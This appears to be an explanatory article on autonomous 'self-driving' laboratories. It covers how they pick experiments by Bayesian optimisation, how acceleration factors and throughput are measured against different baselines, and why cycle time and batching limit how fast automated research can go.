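# What autonomous laboratories reveal about the speed limits of automated research

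## What does an autonomous laboratory do?

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Chemists and materials scientists usually call this a self-driving lab. An early one, in the 2000s, worked on yeast genetics, and later ones have searched for drugs, catalysts and better thin films. People still set the goal, decide what the machines may vary and refill the supplies, but they no longer decide what to try after each result.

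These laboratories offer evidence about what sets the pace of research when machines do it. Software can pick an experiment in seconds or minutes, but yeast still takes days to grow, and somebody still has to establish that a surprising result is true. Research groups have run such laboratories for about twenty years and have timed many of the steps, so there are at least partial answers.

### One turn of the loop

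In *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials*, MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2019) used a robot called Ada at the University of British Columbia to improve a type of organic film common in perovskite solar cells. The film carries positive charge, and the aim was to make the charge move through it as easily as possible. Ada could change two settings, the amount of a cobalt compound mixed into the film (the dopant) and the number of seconds the film spent in hot air (the annealing time).

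In each cycle, an algorithm uses the record of every recipe tried so far and its score to pick a new dopant ratio and heating time. Control software turns these into robot instructions. The arm mixes the stock solutions, drips a tenth of a millilitre onto a spinning glass slide, holds the slide in hot air for the chosen time and cools it over a fan for three minutes. The robot then photographs the resulting film and measures how much light it transmits and reflects and how well it conducts. The software combines these readings into a single score and adds it to the record, and the algorithm picks again. One sample took about 20 minutes.

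Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because no person decides anything between rounds. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists much the same steps for every autonomous laboratory: represent what is known, select an experiment, translate it into a protocol, execute it, analyse the data, update the model, and repeat.

Measuring how easily charge moves through a film usually requires a complete multilayer device, which takes far too long to build for Ada's 20-minute loop. MacLeod and colleagues therefore devised a stand-in they call pseudomobility, the film's conductance divided by the share of light that its oxidised molecules absorb. Ada could measure this quantity quickly, but how useful its answer is depends on how well pseudomobility tracks real mobility. At 20 minutes each, 35 samples take less than 12 hours of machine work. The paper gives "under 30 h" for each 35-sample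 campaign, which includes the time people spent restocking Ada after every seven samples.

A later version of Ada had a second robot arm and much more storage. In MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022), *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*, it made palladium films while varying the fuel blend, the fuel-to-oxidiser ratio, the concentration of the solution and the annealing temperature. It processed about two samples an hour and could run 40 to 60 experiments before its supplies ran out. The search aimed for high conductivity and a low annealing temperature, but these goals conflict, so it returned a set of best compromises. People had chosen the four variables, narrowed the fuels to two and picked the eight recipes that started each campaign.

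### How the software picks

Most of these laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to score each possible next experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the method's two parts. The first is a surrogate model, a quick statistical substitute for the experiment. It predicts the result of any untried recipe and gives a margin of uncertainty. It usually assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so the margin is narrow near tested recipes and wide in untested regions.

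The other part, the acquisition function, turns each prediction and its margin into a priority. A common choice is expected improvement, which is the amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, averaged over the model's range of possible outcomes, with any outcome worse than the current best counted as zero. Suppose the best film so far scores 10. The model predicts 10.2 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For recipe B, which lies in an untested region, it predicts only 9, with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.20 for A and about 0.40 for B. The robot tests B next, although its predicted score is lower, because its wide margin leaves room for a large gain and a poor result would use up only one experiment. After that test, the margin around B shrinks, and A may well have the higher expected improvement.

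This is the trade-off between exploitation, trying conditions that already look promising, and exploration, trying conditions about which little is known. Ada's algorithm alternated between the two by design. In one of the two 2019 campaigns, its early samples clustered around heavily doped films annealed for more than 200 seconds, which were better than anything nearby. A search that only exploited might have stayed there. Ada's went on to find a better region at a dopant ratio of about 0.4 and about 75 seconds of annealing, where the other campaign also ended. Two runs with two variables are a small test, but they illustrate how exploration can help.

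Real experiments are noisier than this account suggests. The same recipe can score differently on two tries, and Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that an algorithm may sensibly propose repeating a condition to find out how much the scores vary. Noise also slows the search. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) added random error to a simulated six-variable problem and found that the optimiser performed worse as the error grew. They conclude that running more experiments often cannot make up for imprecise ones.

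### From DENDRAL to language models

Ada found a good recipe but didn't explain why it worked. The researchers later worked out from Ada's photographs that heavily doped films had looked attractive because films with less dopant tended to pull apart into droplets when heated. King builds his classification of systems around this difference between finding a result and explaining it. An AI scientific assistant helps with a task such as literature search or data analysis under close human direction. An agentic scientific system plans and carries out many-step research on a computer, from reading papers to running code and drafting the report, and may do no physical experiments. A self-driving laboratory selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a domain that people have defined. King reserves the name AI Scientist for a system that also forms hypotheses, derives predictions that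 an experiment could contradict, and revises those hypotheses in light of the results. He accepts that the classes overlap. An AI Scientist that runs its own physical laboratory also has an older name, robot scientist.

Programs that reason about science came before robots that run experiments. DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the 1960s, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which an instrument produces by breaking molecules up and weighing the pieces. BACON, a later program, recovered known scientific laws from tables of numbers. People supplied the data for both programs. According to King, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues.

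King's group then joined the reasoning to the robotics. Its first robot scientist, Adam, went into service at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam used a logical model of yeast metabolism to look for enzymes whose genes nobody had identified, proposed candidate genes, and tested each one by growing yeast strains that lacked it. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug discovery and relied more on statistics than on explicit hypotheses. In *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015), Eve chose compounds in batches of 64, favouring those with either high predicted activity or high uncertainty, the same trade-off that Ada made.

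King calls Adam the ancestor of AI Scientists and Eve the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. He helped build both, so his claims should be treated with some caution, but *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026), a review, also credits them with setting the template and describes a parallel line of work in programmable chemistry. Ada and the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, belong to the wave of materials laboratories that followed.

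Later laboratories added language models. Coscientist, an early example, connected GPT-4 to literature search, code and laboratory instruments. Newer systems differ in which parts of the loop the model handles. The agent in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) sets up a Bayesian optimisation campaign, leaves routine choices to the optimiser and steps in when the campaign needs revising. In one five-day chemistry campaign of 23 experiments, the yield rose from 30% to 59%. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026) let an agent select measurements and interpret the spectra, but only within limits that people had set for the campaign. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), researchers there have also added language models and automated reasoning to the older system Eve for closed-loop work on yeast.

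*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares two methods of choosing experiments, Bayesian optimisation and the language model Claude Opus 5. Each method chose mixtures of food colouring and water for a robot to prepare, with the aim of matching a target colour. Bayesian optimisation matched two of the three targets, after 21 and 34 mixtures, and missed the third within the limit of 48. Claude matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11. The gap is partly due to the Bayesian campaigns choosing their first 12 mixtures at random, since Claude matched two of its targets in fewer than 12. With only one run per method and target, luck could account for some of the rest. Every campaign of 48 mixtures took about four hours, or five minutes a mixture, with either method.

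### What "faster" can mean

In that test, Claude needed to try fewer mixtures than another method to reach the same target. The number of experiments saved means little without knowing what the other method was, since beating random guessing is much easier than beating a good optimiser. It also doesn't account for how long each experiment takes.

Robot builders often quote throughput, the number of experiments completed per unit of time. Volk and Abolhasani ask for two figures, the maximum throughput and the rate achieved in practice, because one of their own platforms could take 1,200 measurements an hour at full speed but took about 100 an hour on the slower reactions they were studying. Even the rate achieved in practice can mislead. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, and a typical experiment ran for four days, so it could start about 4,000 experiments before the first result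 was available to inform any of them. Its cycle time, the time from choosing an experiment to having a result that can inform the next choice, was four days. A laboratory with a four-day cycle can use the results of one round to plan the next only about 90 times a year, however many robots it has.

Recent work shows the same split on a larger scale. For *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, OpenAI connected its model to a remote-controlled laboratory run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks and tested more than 36,000 versions of a process for making proteins without living cells. The tests ran in six rounds of roughly 6,000 versions each, so the model had only five chances to change its plans based on the results.

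Project speedup is the old duration of a whole project divided by its new duration. Most people have this in mind when they ask whether automation makes science faster, but it is the hardest kind of speedup to measure. MacLeod and colleagues write that tuning a film like Ada's often takes months, and Ada's search took little more than a day. Dividing one by the other compares only one step of the work with a rough recollection of how long people need. The project also included building the robot, inventing pseudomobility, preparing the solutions by hand and interpreting the photographs. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, argues that counting experiments is the wrong test, and that an autonomous laboratory succeeds to the extent that people learn faster because of it.

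These figures mean little if the results are wrong. Google recently had AI agents design molecules, test them on a liquid-handling robot and revise the designs. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that in one screen, the readings suggested an improved molecule until a control experiment showed that it did not recognise its target at all. Without the control, the agents would have kept building on the false result. Instead, they changed their design rules, and the next round went better.

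Some people who forecast AI progress expect AI systems to take over AI research itself, and their forecasts depend heavily on how much faster research goes once machines carry out most of its steps. Autonomous laboratories are one of the few places where people have handed over the steps and timed the result. Chemistry may be a poor guide to AI research, though, because an AI experiment is a program running on a chip, and nothing in it has to grow, dry or cool. Coley, who builds autonomous laboratories at MIT, points out that bounded, self-checking search has already worked in fully digital fields, where a system can score its own progress by simulation. How far the laboratories' results apply to AI research depends on why the laboratories are slow. Adam's four days are spent waiting for yeast, which no AI developer will have to do. But a score that is only a proxy for what people care about,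 or a result that nobody has checked against a control, can turn up just as easily on a computer.

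## How many experiments does automated planning save?

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025), a review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues in Digital Discovery, notes that claims about how much autonomous laboratories accelerate research range from 2 times to 1,000 times. The review measures acceleration by the number of experiments a laboratory needs to reach a goal. In the median result, an algorithm needed a sixth as many experiments as the strategy it was compared with, which was usually picking recipes at random. That saving applies to only one step of a project, the search for a good recipe. Only a few studies have compared the algorithms with skilled people, and in the best of them the algorithms' advantage looks smaller.

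### Counting experiments

The acceleration factor, AF, compares two searches for the same target. Let n_ref be the number of experiments a reference strategy runs before its best result reaches the target, and n_alg the number the algorithm runs. Then

AF = n_ref / n_alg

Random picking is a convenient reference because its performance is easy to calculate. Suppose any recipe in the top 1% would be good enough. One random pick misses with probability 0.99, and n picks all miss with probability 0.99ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69. So a random search has an even chance of success after about 69 experiments, and an AF of 6 cuts that to about 12. At Ada's original pace of 20 minutes a film, the time falls from 23 hours to four. More generally, if F(y) is the share of all possible recipes that score below y, the median best score after n random picks is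 the y for which F(y)ⁿ = 1/2.

The enhancement factor, EF, holds the number of experiments fixed and compares the results:

EF(n) = algorithm's best result after n experiments / reference's best result after n experiments

If the algorithm's best film scores 12 after 30 experiments and the random search's best scores 10, the EF is 1.2. This number is hard to interpret. The typical first random pick is the median recipe, so the EF can't exceed the best possible score divided by the median score, a ratio that Adesiji and colleagues call the contrast. If the best recipe is only 1.3 times as good as the median one, even a perfect algorithm can't have an EF above 1.3. The EF also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every score in the example lowers the EF from 1.2 to about 1.02, although both searches are as good as before.

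AF has neither problem because it counts experiments. The review tested this by simulating searches of five imaginary materials that differed only in contrast. The EFs varied widely, but the AFs hardly changed.

### What the review found

A search of the Scopus database for "self-driving lab" found 111 studies, only about 40% of which tried to benchmark their performance. (A broader search, for "Bayesian optimization" with "benchmark", found 4,245 publications, but most of those outside materials science tested algorithms on mathematical functions or look-up tables built to be difficult.) The laboratory studies yielded 33 acceleration factors from 23 papers, ranging from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The median probably overstates the typical acceleration slightly, because a group whose algorithm barely beat random picking has little reason to publish the comparison.

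Adesiji and colleagues also report that AF tends to rise with the number of variables, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". The individual values support this only loosely. The median AF is 2.5 for problems with up to three variables, 10 for those with four, and about 7 for those with five or more. The algorithms seem to gain more once a problem has several variables, but the median does not rise further beyond four.

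EF follows a more regular pattern. It rises at first, peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, and then declines. Early on, the algorithm has too little data to choose much better than chance. Later, it has found most of the possible improvement, and random search slowly catches up. A search with four variables would therefore show its largest advantage after about 40 to 80 experiments. Ada's first campaigns, with 35 samples and two variables, fall within the peak range at 17.5 samples per variable. The algorithm did not end up behind random search in any of the studies.

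The height of the peak varies widely, mostly because researchers use EF to mean two things. Studies that compare the best property value found have EFs between 1 and 2. Others compare how many good recipes each search found, and report EFs as high as 23.

### Six times fewer than what?

The review's conclusion describes the factor of 6 as an advantage over random sampling. But the median mixes several kinds of reference, and sorting the 33 values by reference gives very different answers:

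| Reference strategy | Number of AFs | Median AF | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread plan (grid or Latin hypercube) | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Random picks | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| Human choice | 2 | 1.3 | both 1.3 |

These groups are small and cover different problems, so the medians are only a rough guide, but the evenly spread plans stand out as easy to beat. A grid tests every combination of a few settings of each variable, and a Latin hypercube spreads a chosen number of points evenly across every variable's range. Neither uses results as they come in. Both also cover the ranges unevenly if they stop early, so comparisons tend to count every experiment in the plan.

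BEAR, a robot that prints plastic structures and tests their toughness, shows how much this matters. In *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020) compared BEAR's optimiser with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The review, from the same Boston University group, lists an AF of 18 when the target is the toughest structure on the grid and 56.25 when it is the toughest that the optimiser reached within a time budget. These figures equal 1,800 divided by 100 and by 32, so they apparently count all the grid's repeat tests. If each design had been tested once, the AFs would have been 6 and about 19. A team that included two of the BEAR paper's authors later simulated searches on the toughness data, with random selection as the reference, and got AFs of 2, 4 and 8 depending on the algorithm.

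Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting quantum dots, has an AF of 37.5 in the review. It first made 150 samples on a Latin hypercube covering nine variables, and the best had a light yield of 151%. (These dots can emit two photons for each one they absorb.) The optimiser, trained on all 150 results, then reached 158% in four more experiments. The AF is 150 divided by 4, but the optimiser needed the first 150 results to choose those four experiments, so reaching 158% took 154 in total. The four extra experiments produced a useful improvement, but they don't show that the optimiser would have needed only four without the earlier results.

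The largest AF, 100, belongs to Ada's palladium films. The target was a given "hypervolume", which measures the overall quality of the set of compromises found between conductivity and annealing temperature. Ada's algorithm reached it in 100 steps, while random picking took 10,000. MacLeod and colleagues ran both searches on a model fitted to the films they had made, since making 10,000 films would have taken Ada about seven months at two samples an hour. The algorithm's lead is still impressive, but sounds much smaller, when the two searches are compared after the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the algorithm's hypervolume was twice that of the random search.

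Most of the evidence is second-hand in this sense. Of the 33 AFs, the review classes 19 as retrospective, meaning that software replayed a search using existing results, and seven as computational, from searches of simulated materials. Replays need no new experiments, so researchers can repeat them hundreds of times with different starting points. But the algorithm can choose only among recorded recipes, and a recipe that got a lucky reading gives the same reading every time. This can overstate the algorithm's advantage, but replays can also understate it. If an optimiser collected the original data, good recipes are over-represented in it, so random picks from that data will do better than random picks from the full range of possibilities.

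That leaves seven AFs that the review classes as experimental. One comes from a catalyst study that, according to the review, reused another team's data, and another compares two versions of Bayesian optimisation. The remaining five come from four studies: BEAR, Smart Dope, a perovskite film study with an AF of 2.5 against a grid, and a search for gold nanoparticles with an AF of 10 against random picks. One team working on perovskite solar cells tested its optimiser both in simulation and in the laboratory. On a model of the manufacturing process, the optimiser had an AF of 61 against a Latin hypercube. In the laboratory, where the team made real films and had a budget of under 100 conditions, it found four times as many good films as the hypercube in 85 tries. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

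The AF depends on the target as much as on the reference. A random search has an even chance of hitting the top 10% after about 7 picks, the top 1% after 69 and the top 0.1% after 693. When results vary smoothly across the search space, an algorithm may need only a few extra experiments to get from each of these targets to the next, so its AF grows as the target gets harder. In the review's simulations, AF rose throughout each search and was largest when the algorithm reached the optimum. A group that sets the target at the best result its algorithm achieved will therefore report an AF near the top of the possible range. This is a reasonable target, since people often want the best result, but someone who needs only a good material should expect a smaller saving.

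Changing the goal can remove the saving altogether. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, used four sets of 2,121 catalysts, each covering the mixtures of up to four out of six metals in steps of 10%. Earlier experiments had measured every catalyst, so the team could replay searches from many random starting points. They tested several goals, including finding any catalyst in the top 1%, finding all 21 of them, and learning to predict the activity of untested catalysts. Depending on the goal and the type of model, the algorithms ranged from about 20 times faster than random picking to drastically slower. One cause is that an algorithm that avoids bad catalysts learns little about them, so it may find the best catalyst quickly but still be poorly prepared to predict the activity of the rest.

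These counts also tend to leave out the experiments that people ran beforehand to decide which variables to change and over what range. Adesiji and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest running long campaigns, to spread the preliminary work over more experiments.

### Against chemists

A laboratory manager deciding whether to buy an optimiser would want to know how it compares with the laboratory's own chemists. The clearest AF for this comparison comes from a simulated problem with one variable, the temperature at which to make a material. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature, while Bayesian optimisation needed ten if given suitable settings, an AF of about 1.3. But with a single variable, a person can plot the results and see where the peak must be, so an algorithm can add little.

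The other human entry in the review's table concerns battery electrolytes. Random picking appears to have been 1.3 times as efficient as a person, and an optimiser 6 times as efficient as random picking. These factors multiply if the target is the same, so the optimiser would be nearly eight times as efficient as the person. One entry is weak evidence, but it suggests that human choice isn't always a stronger baseline than random picking.

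A much larger test, reported in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021), was a game in which players chose the base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a palladium-catalysed reaction from the synthesis of a drug candidate. The team had already run all 1,728 possible combinations in the laboratory, so each choice returned a measured yield. Fifty chemists and engineers from Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities played. They chose five experiments at a time, up to a limit of 100, without books or internet. The optimiser had the same limits, but it had no built-in knowledge of chemistry and picked its first five experiments at random.

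The chemists' first five experiments found yields about 15 percentage points higher, on average, than the optimiser's. By the fifteenth experiment the optimiser's average had passed theirs, and after the twenty-fifth the difference was statistically significant. Every run of the optimiser reached a yield above 99% within the budget, while 28 of the 50 people came within 1% of the best yield. The three best combinations all used the same unconventional ligand, and one of the paper's referees thought the experts had tended to avoid unfamiliar ligands.

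The review's summary of this game understates how well the chemists did. It describes the problem as having ten dimensions and reports that no expert found the optimum, but the supplement by Shields and colleagues lists five variables and the 28 near-perfect scores. Many players also stopped before using all their experiments, some because they thought they had finished, so the team calculated two extreme cases. The optimiser clearly outperforms the players if those who quit would never have improved, but there is no significant difference if each of them would have reached 100% in the next batch. The true result lies between these extremes, both of which the team considers unrealistic.

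The game also allows a rough comparison of two baselines, random picking and chemists, on a single problem. A player picking at random without repeats would need about 360 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the three best combinations. The optimiser typically found one within 50, which gives an AF of at least about 7, close to the review's median. Yet more than half the chemists got within 1% of the best yield in 100 experiments or fewer. An optimiser with an AF of 7 against random picking may therefore have a far smaller lead over people who know the subject.

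The chemists' knowledge helped mainly at the start. When the team gave the optimiser the players' first five choices instead of random ones, it began with better yields, but its later progress was almost the same. People had already helped the optimiser by deciding which 1,728 combinations to include. For example, they had excluded one class of ligands because of what they knew about how the reaction works.

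One referee objected to this in the *Peer Review File* (2021) that Nature published with the paper, arguing that an algorithm for saving experiments was unnecessary when there were only 1,728 combinations and all had been measured in advance. The authors replied that they needed a complete set of results to compare many runs fairly, which seems right. But this means the fairest comparison with humans comes from a problem small enough to solve by testing every combination.

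Shields and colleagues also tested simpler ways of planning, on six reactions with existing data and a budget of 50 experiments. One was to run 45 experiments at random, fit a simple equation to the results, and then try the five recipes with the highest predicted yields. Bayesian optimisation beat this by only 1 to 3 percentage points of yield on average. Its average lead was equally small over a D-optimal design, a standard statistical method for choosing an informative set of experiments in advance. Both leads were small even though the team had tuned the optimiser on these same reactions. Its main advantage was reliability, since its worst run finished 4 to 13 points above the random plan's worst run.

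These are better baselines than random picking alone for judging what a closed loop adds. Both use a model, but only once, near the end, whereas the optimiser uses one after every batch. If such a plan gets within a few points of the best yield, much of the benefit comes from fitting a model at all. But the test measured yield after a fixed number of experiments, and the loop may still save many experiments for someone who needs those last few points.

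### Noise and narrow peaks

The number of experiments an algorithm needs depends heavily on how sharply results change between similar recipes. The optimiser uses each measurement to estimate the results of similar recipes. When results change gradually, these estimates hold across a wide range of recipes, and a few dozen measurements may be enough to map the whole space. Steep changes limit the estimates to very similar recipes, so the search can miss a narrow peak even after testing a recipe close to it.

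Adesiji and colleagues tested how the sharpness of a peak affects the search, using imaginary materials with two variables and a single peak. They measured sharpness by the steepest slope anywhere in the space, after rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1. The number of experiments the algorithm needed grew linearly with that slope. Sharper peaks slowed random picking even more, so the algorithm's maximum advantage over it was larger. That advantage can't keep growing indefinitely, because if one good recipe sits in completely flat surroundings, earlier results give no hint of where it is, and an algorithm can do no better than picking at random without repeats.

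The rescaling also explains why people help so much by choosing sensible ranges. Halving a variable's range around the right region doubles the peak's width relative to that range, which makes the search easier before the algorithm starts.

Noise increases the number of experiments needed because it makes real differences between recipes harder to detect. Suppose two recipes differ by one unit and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each recipe must be measured eight times for the difference to be twice its standard error. If the error is halved, two measurements of each are enough. An optimiser doesn't have to repeat every recipe eight times, since it can pool information from similar recipes, but it still needs more measurements when there is more noise. Pooling is less useful when small changes to a recipe have large effects. Accordingly, noise did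 the most damage in the simulations on the sharpest peaks, where the number of experiments needed rose drastically. For a laboratory with a difficult problem, a more precise instrument may save more experiments than a better algorithm.

### Do harder problems favour the algorithm?

Supporters of these methods can reply that most of the tests were too easy, and that the algorithms should save the most experiments on problems with many variables. Simple arithmetic supports the second point. Suppose a recipe works only if every variable is in the correct third of its range. With four variables, one recipe in 81 works, and a random search has an even chance of finding one after about 56 experiments. With nine variables, one in 19,683 works, and the search needs about 13,600 experiments for the same chance. A grid with five settings per variable grows from 625 points to nearly two million. If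 the number of experiments an algorithm needs is roughly proportional to the number of variables, as the peak at 10 to 20 experiments per variable suggests, it would need 90 to 180 with nine variables. People presumably struggle with more variables too, since nobody can picture nine dimensions, and Adesiji and colleagues expect the algorithms' lead over human intuition to widen.

Shields and colleagues added two larger problems in response to their referee. Each had seven variables, with 180,000 possible experiments in one case and 312,500 in the other. The optimiser tested only around 0.02% of the possibilities in each. It found conditions giving a 99% yield for one reaction, where the company's usual recipe gave 60%, and 69% for the other, where the published recipe gave 36%. These are the most practically impressive results in the paper, but nobody had adjusted either recipe for the reaction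 in question. A chemist with the same few dozen experiments would surely have improved on them as well. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so an AF can't be calculated.

Physical evidence from problems with many variables is otherwise scarce. Both AFs for ten variables come from computer models, and the one for nine, from Smart Dope, leaves out the 150 training samples. The best physical evidence is probably from the search for gold nanoparticles, which had seven variables and four requirements for how the particles should interact with light. In 30 experiments, random picking sometimes met three of the requirements but never the fourth. The review lists an AF of 10 for this work, but the complete task has no n_ref because random picking never achieved it. The saving on the complete task is therefore unknown and could be larger.

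## How much faster do robots run experiments?

A search takes less time if better planning reduces the number of experiments it needs or if robots run them faster. Published figures for the speedup from robots range from less than twofold to a thousandfold, mostly because the builders compared their robots with very different baselines. Much of the speedup comes from handling many samples at once and working through the night, while a single experiment often finishes no sooner than it would by hand.

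### The mobile robotic chemist

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used a robot to search for mixtures that make hydrogen from water under light. The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, drives between eight stations at the University of Liverpool. It weighs powders, dispenses liquids, puts capped vials under a lamp and carries them to a gas chromatograph, which measures the hydrogen produced. In eight days it ran 688 experiments with ten variables, and the best mixture was six times as active as the initial ones.

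The team estimates that a person could do two such experiments per working day. At that rate, 688 experiments would take 344 working days, or about 480 days with weekends, so the robot was about 60 times faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about 40 times because it counts only working days. Both figures cover running a set of experiments, not a whole project.

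Batching and longer hours roughly account for the factor of 60. According to LabOnline's *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst*, the robot worked 172 of the 192 hours. That is about 150 hours a week, 3.8 times a person's 40. In those 172 hours it completed 43 batches of 16 samples, or one batch every four hours. A person needs the same four hours for one experiment, so batching makes the robot 16 times faster. Multiplying 16 by 3.8 gives about 60, so none of the speedup comes from faster work on individual samples.

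Each sample spent about seven hours in the system. Preparing a batch and exposing it to light took 184 minutes and the chromatograph needed another 232, but the robot could start on one batch while the instrument was still measuring another. The chromatograph therefore limited throughput to 6.2 batches a day. During a 50-day stretch of earlier testing, the robot was busy only about a third of the time. A second chromatograph would have raised throughput much more than a faster arm, which would have gained very little. In *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, Alsaiari (2025) recommends, as a general rule, choosing measurements that keep up with the reaction so that they don't become the bottleneck.

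The gain is small against a better baseline, the semi-automated method that the Liverpool group already had. That method ran 100 experiments a day after a researcher spent half a day setting up. Burger and colleagues estimate that it needs 12 days, including a weekend, to run 1,000 experiments. The mobile robot needs ten days at its average pace, so it is only 1.2 times as fast.

Yet Times Higher Education's *Robot scientist ‘works 1,000 times faster’ than human researchers* gives a far larger figure. That figure compares human labour. A researcher needs 500 days to do 1,000 experiments by hand, but only half a day to set them up on the robot. Similarly, *A vending machine for drug-like molecules* reports that automated synthesis improved "user efficiency" tenfold, and more than a hundredfold when the machine made molecules in parallel. Savings like these matter a great deal to a laboratory's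 budget, but they don't measure how much sooner the results arrive.

### Twenty compounds in 72 hours

*A robotic system for automated chemical synthesis of therapeutic agents* (Bao, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that made 20 candidate dyes for showing surgeons where nerves are. The robot took 72 hours, compared with 120 hours to make the same 20 by hand, so it was about 1.7 times as fast. This is far less than the mobile robot's 60-fold speedup, partly because the chemists in the comparison also made their compounds in parallel.

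It is harder here to tell how much time was saved by running at night. If the 120 hours are elapsed time, the work went from five days to three. If they are working hours, a person would need 15 eight-hour days, so the saving in elapsed time would be larger.

The robot's products were also less pure, averaging 51% against 74% by hand, and its average yield was 29% against 47%. Seven of the robot's compounds were more than 70% pure, compared with 13 of those made by hand. These figures, from Bao and colleagues' own table, don't support their description of purity and yield as similar. Average yield per hour was almost the same for both methods, so the robot finished sooner mainly by making less of each compound. That may be a good trade for a first screening test, which needs only a little material.

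The same group had earlier made more than 200 related compounds by hand over two years. At that rate, 20 compounds would take about ten weeks, and the robot would look 24 times faster. But those two years presumably included a lot of work besides synthesis, so the direct comparison is better.

### Measuring while the conditions change

Some laboratories do speed up the experiment itself. In a flow reactor, pumps push the ingredients through a heated tube, and the reaction lasts as long as the liquid stays in the tube. To test a different reaction time, the laboratory changes the pump speed and waits for the output to settle. Milad Abolhasani, whose group at North Carolina State University builds such systems, says in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* that a ten-minute reaction means waiting 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement.

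His group's alternative is to slow the pumps gradually and never stop measuring. Each portion of liquid then stays in the tube slightly longer than the one before it, and a spectrometer reads each portion as it comes out. Suppose the pump setting corresponds to a reaction time of τ₀ at the start and rises by α minutes every minute. Once the liquid from before the change has left, the portion that comes out at time t has reacted for

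τ = (1 − e^(−α)) × (t + τ₀/α)

With τ₀ at one minute and α at about 0.49, a reading after 10 minutes corresponds to a reaction time of about 4.65 minutes, and a reading after 20 minutes to about 8.5. Reaching a steady state for the 4.65-minute reaction time alone would take 18.6 minutes. One gradual run therefore takes about as long as one ordinary experiment and covers the whole range of reaction times.

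In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari, Dickerson and colleagues (2025) tried this on quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on how they grow. Fifteen runs took six hours and produced 234 readings, taken at half-minute steps of reaction time. The team calculated that steady-state experiments would have needed 4,414 minutes, or about three days, to cover the same conditions. Their method collected the data 12.3 times faster and used 15.6 times less material. NC State's *Prof. Abolhasani and Colleagues Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery* rounds the gain to "at least 10 times more data" in the same period.

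None of this gain comes from parallel samples or night work. It depends on how finely the runs are divided, and one-minute steps would cut the factor to about 6. The 234 readings are also less varied than 234 separate experiments would be. Each run changed only the reaction time and held the other five settings fixed, so the readings cover just 15 combinations of temperatures and concentrations. Some accuracy is lost too. Colours measured during these runs typically differed from steady-state values by 4.1 nanometres, while repeats of one steady-state experiment varied by about 1.2.

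The closed loop still ran at the old pace. After the team trained a model on the fast data, the optimiser ran ten steady-state experiments, one after another, for each of four target colours. The large batch of early data gave the search a good start, with first tries missing their targets by 1.6 to 4.3 nanometres. The slower sequential experiments then produced a dot within one nanometre in every campaign. This differs from NC State's account, which says the system found the best candidates on its first try after training.

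### Ten rounds of 100, or 100 rounds of 10

The highest throughput figures of 2026 come from putting more samples on each plate. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Its index-card-sized plates have 1,536 wells each, so that is about 1,430 plates a week, or one every seven minutes. The article also puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times that of a human researcher but gives no baseline, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

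The software chooses all the experiments on a plate before any result comes in, so it can't use the result of one to choose another. Suppose a coating fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and each test shows only whether it failed. Ten evenly spaced tests in one batch narrow the answer to a range of about 93 degrees. Ten tests in sequence, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow it to one degree. A single batch would need 1,023 tests to do as well.

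A laboratory with a cycle time of one day and a budget of 1,000 experiments can run 10 rounds of 100 or 100 rounds of 10. In a simple model of the difference, each experiment makes a small change to the best recipe so far, with an effect drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The best result of each round becomes the starting point for the next. On average, the best of 100 draws is an improvement of 2.5 units, and the best of 10 is an improvement of 1.5 units.

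| | 10 rounds of 100 | 100 rounds of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 10 days | 100 days |
| Throughput | 100 a day | 10 a day |
| Chances to use earlier results | 9 | 99 |
| Progress after 10 days | 25 units | 15 units |
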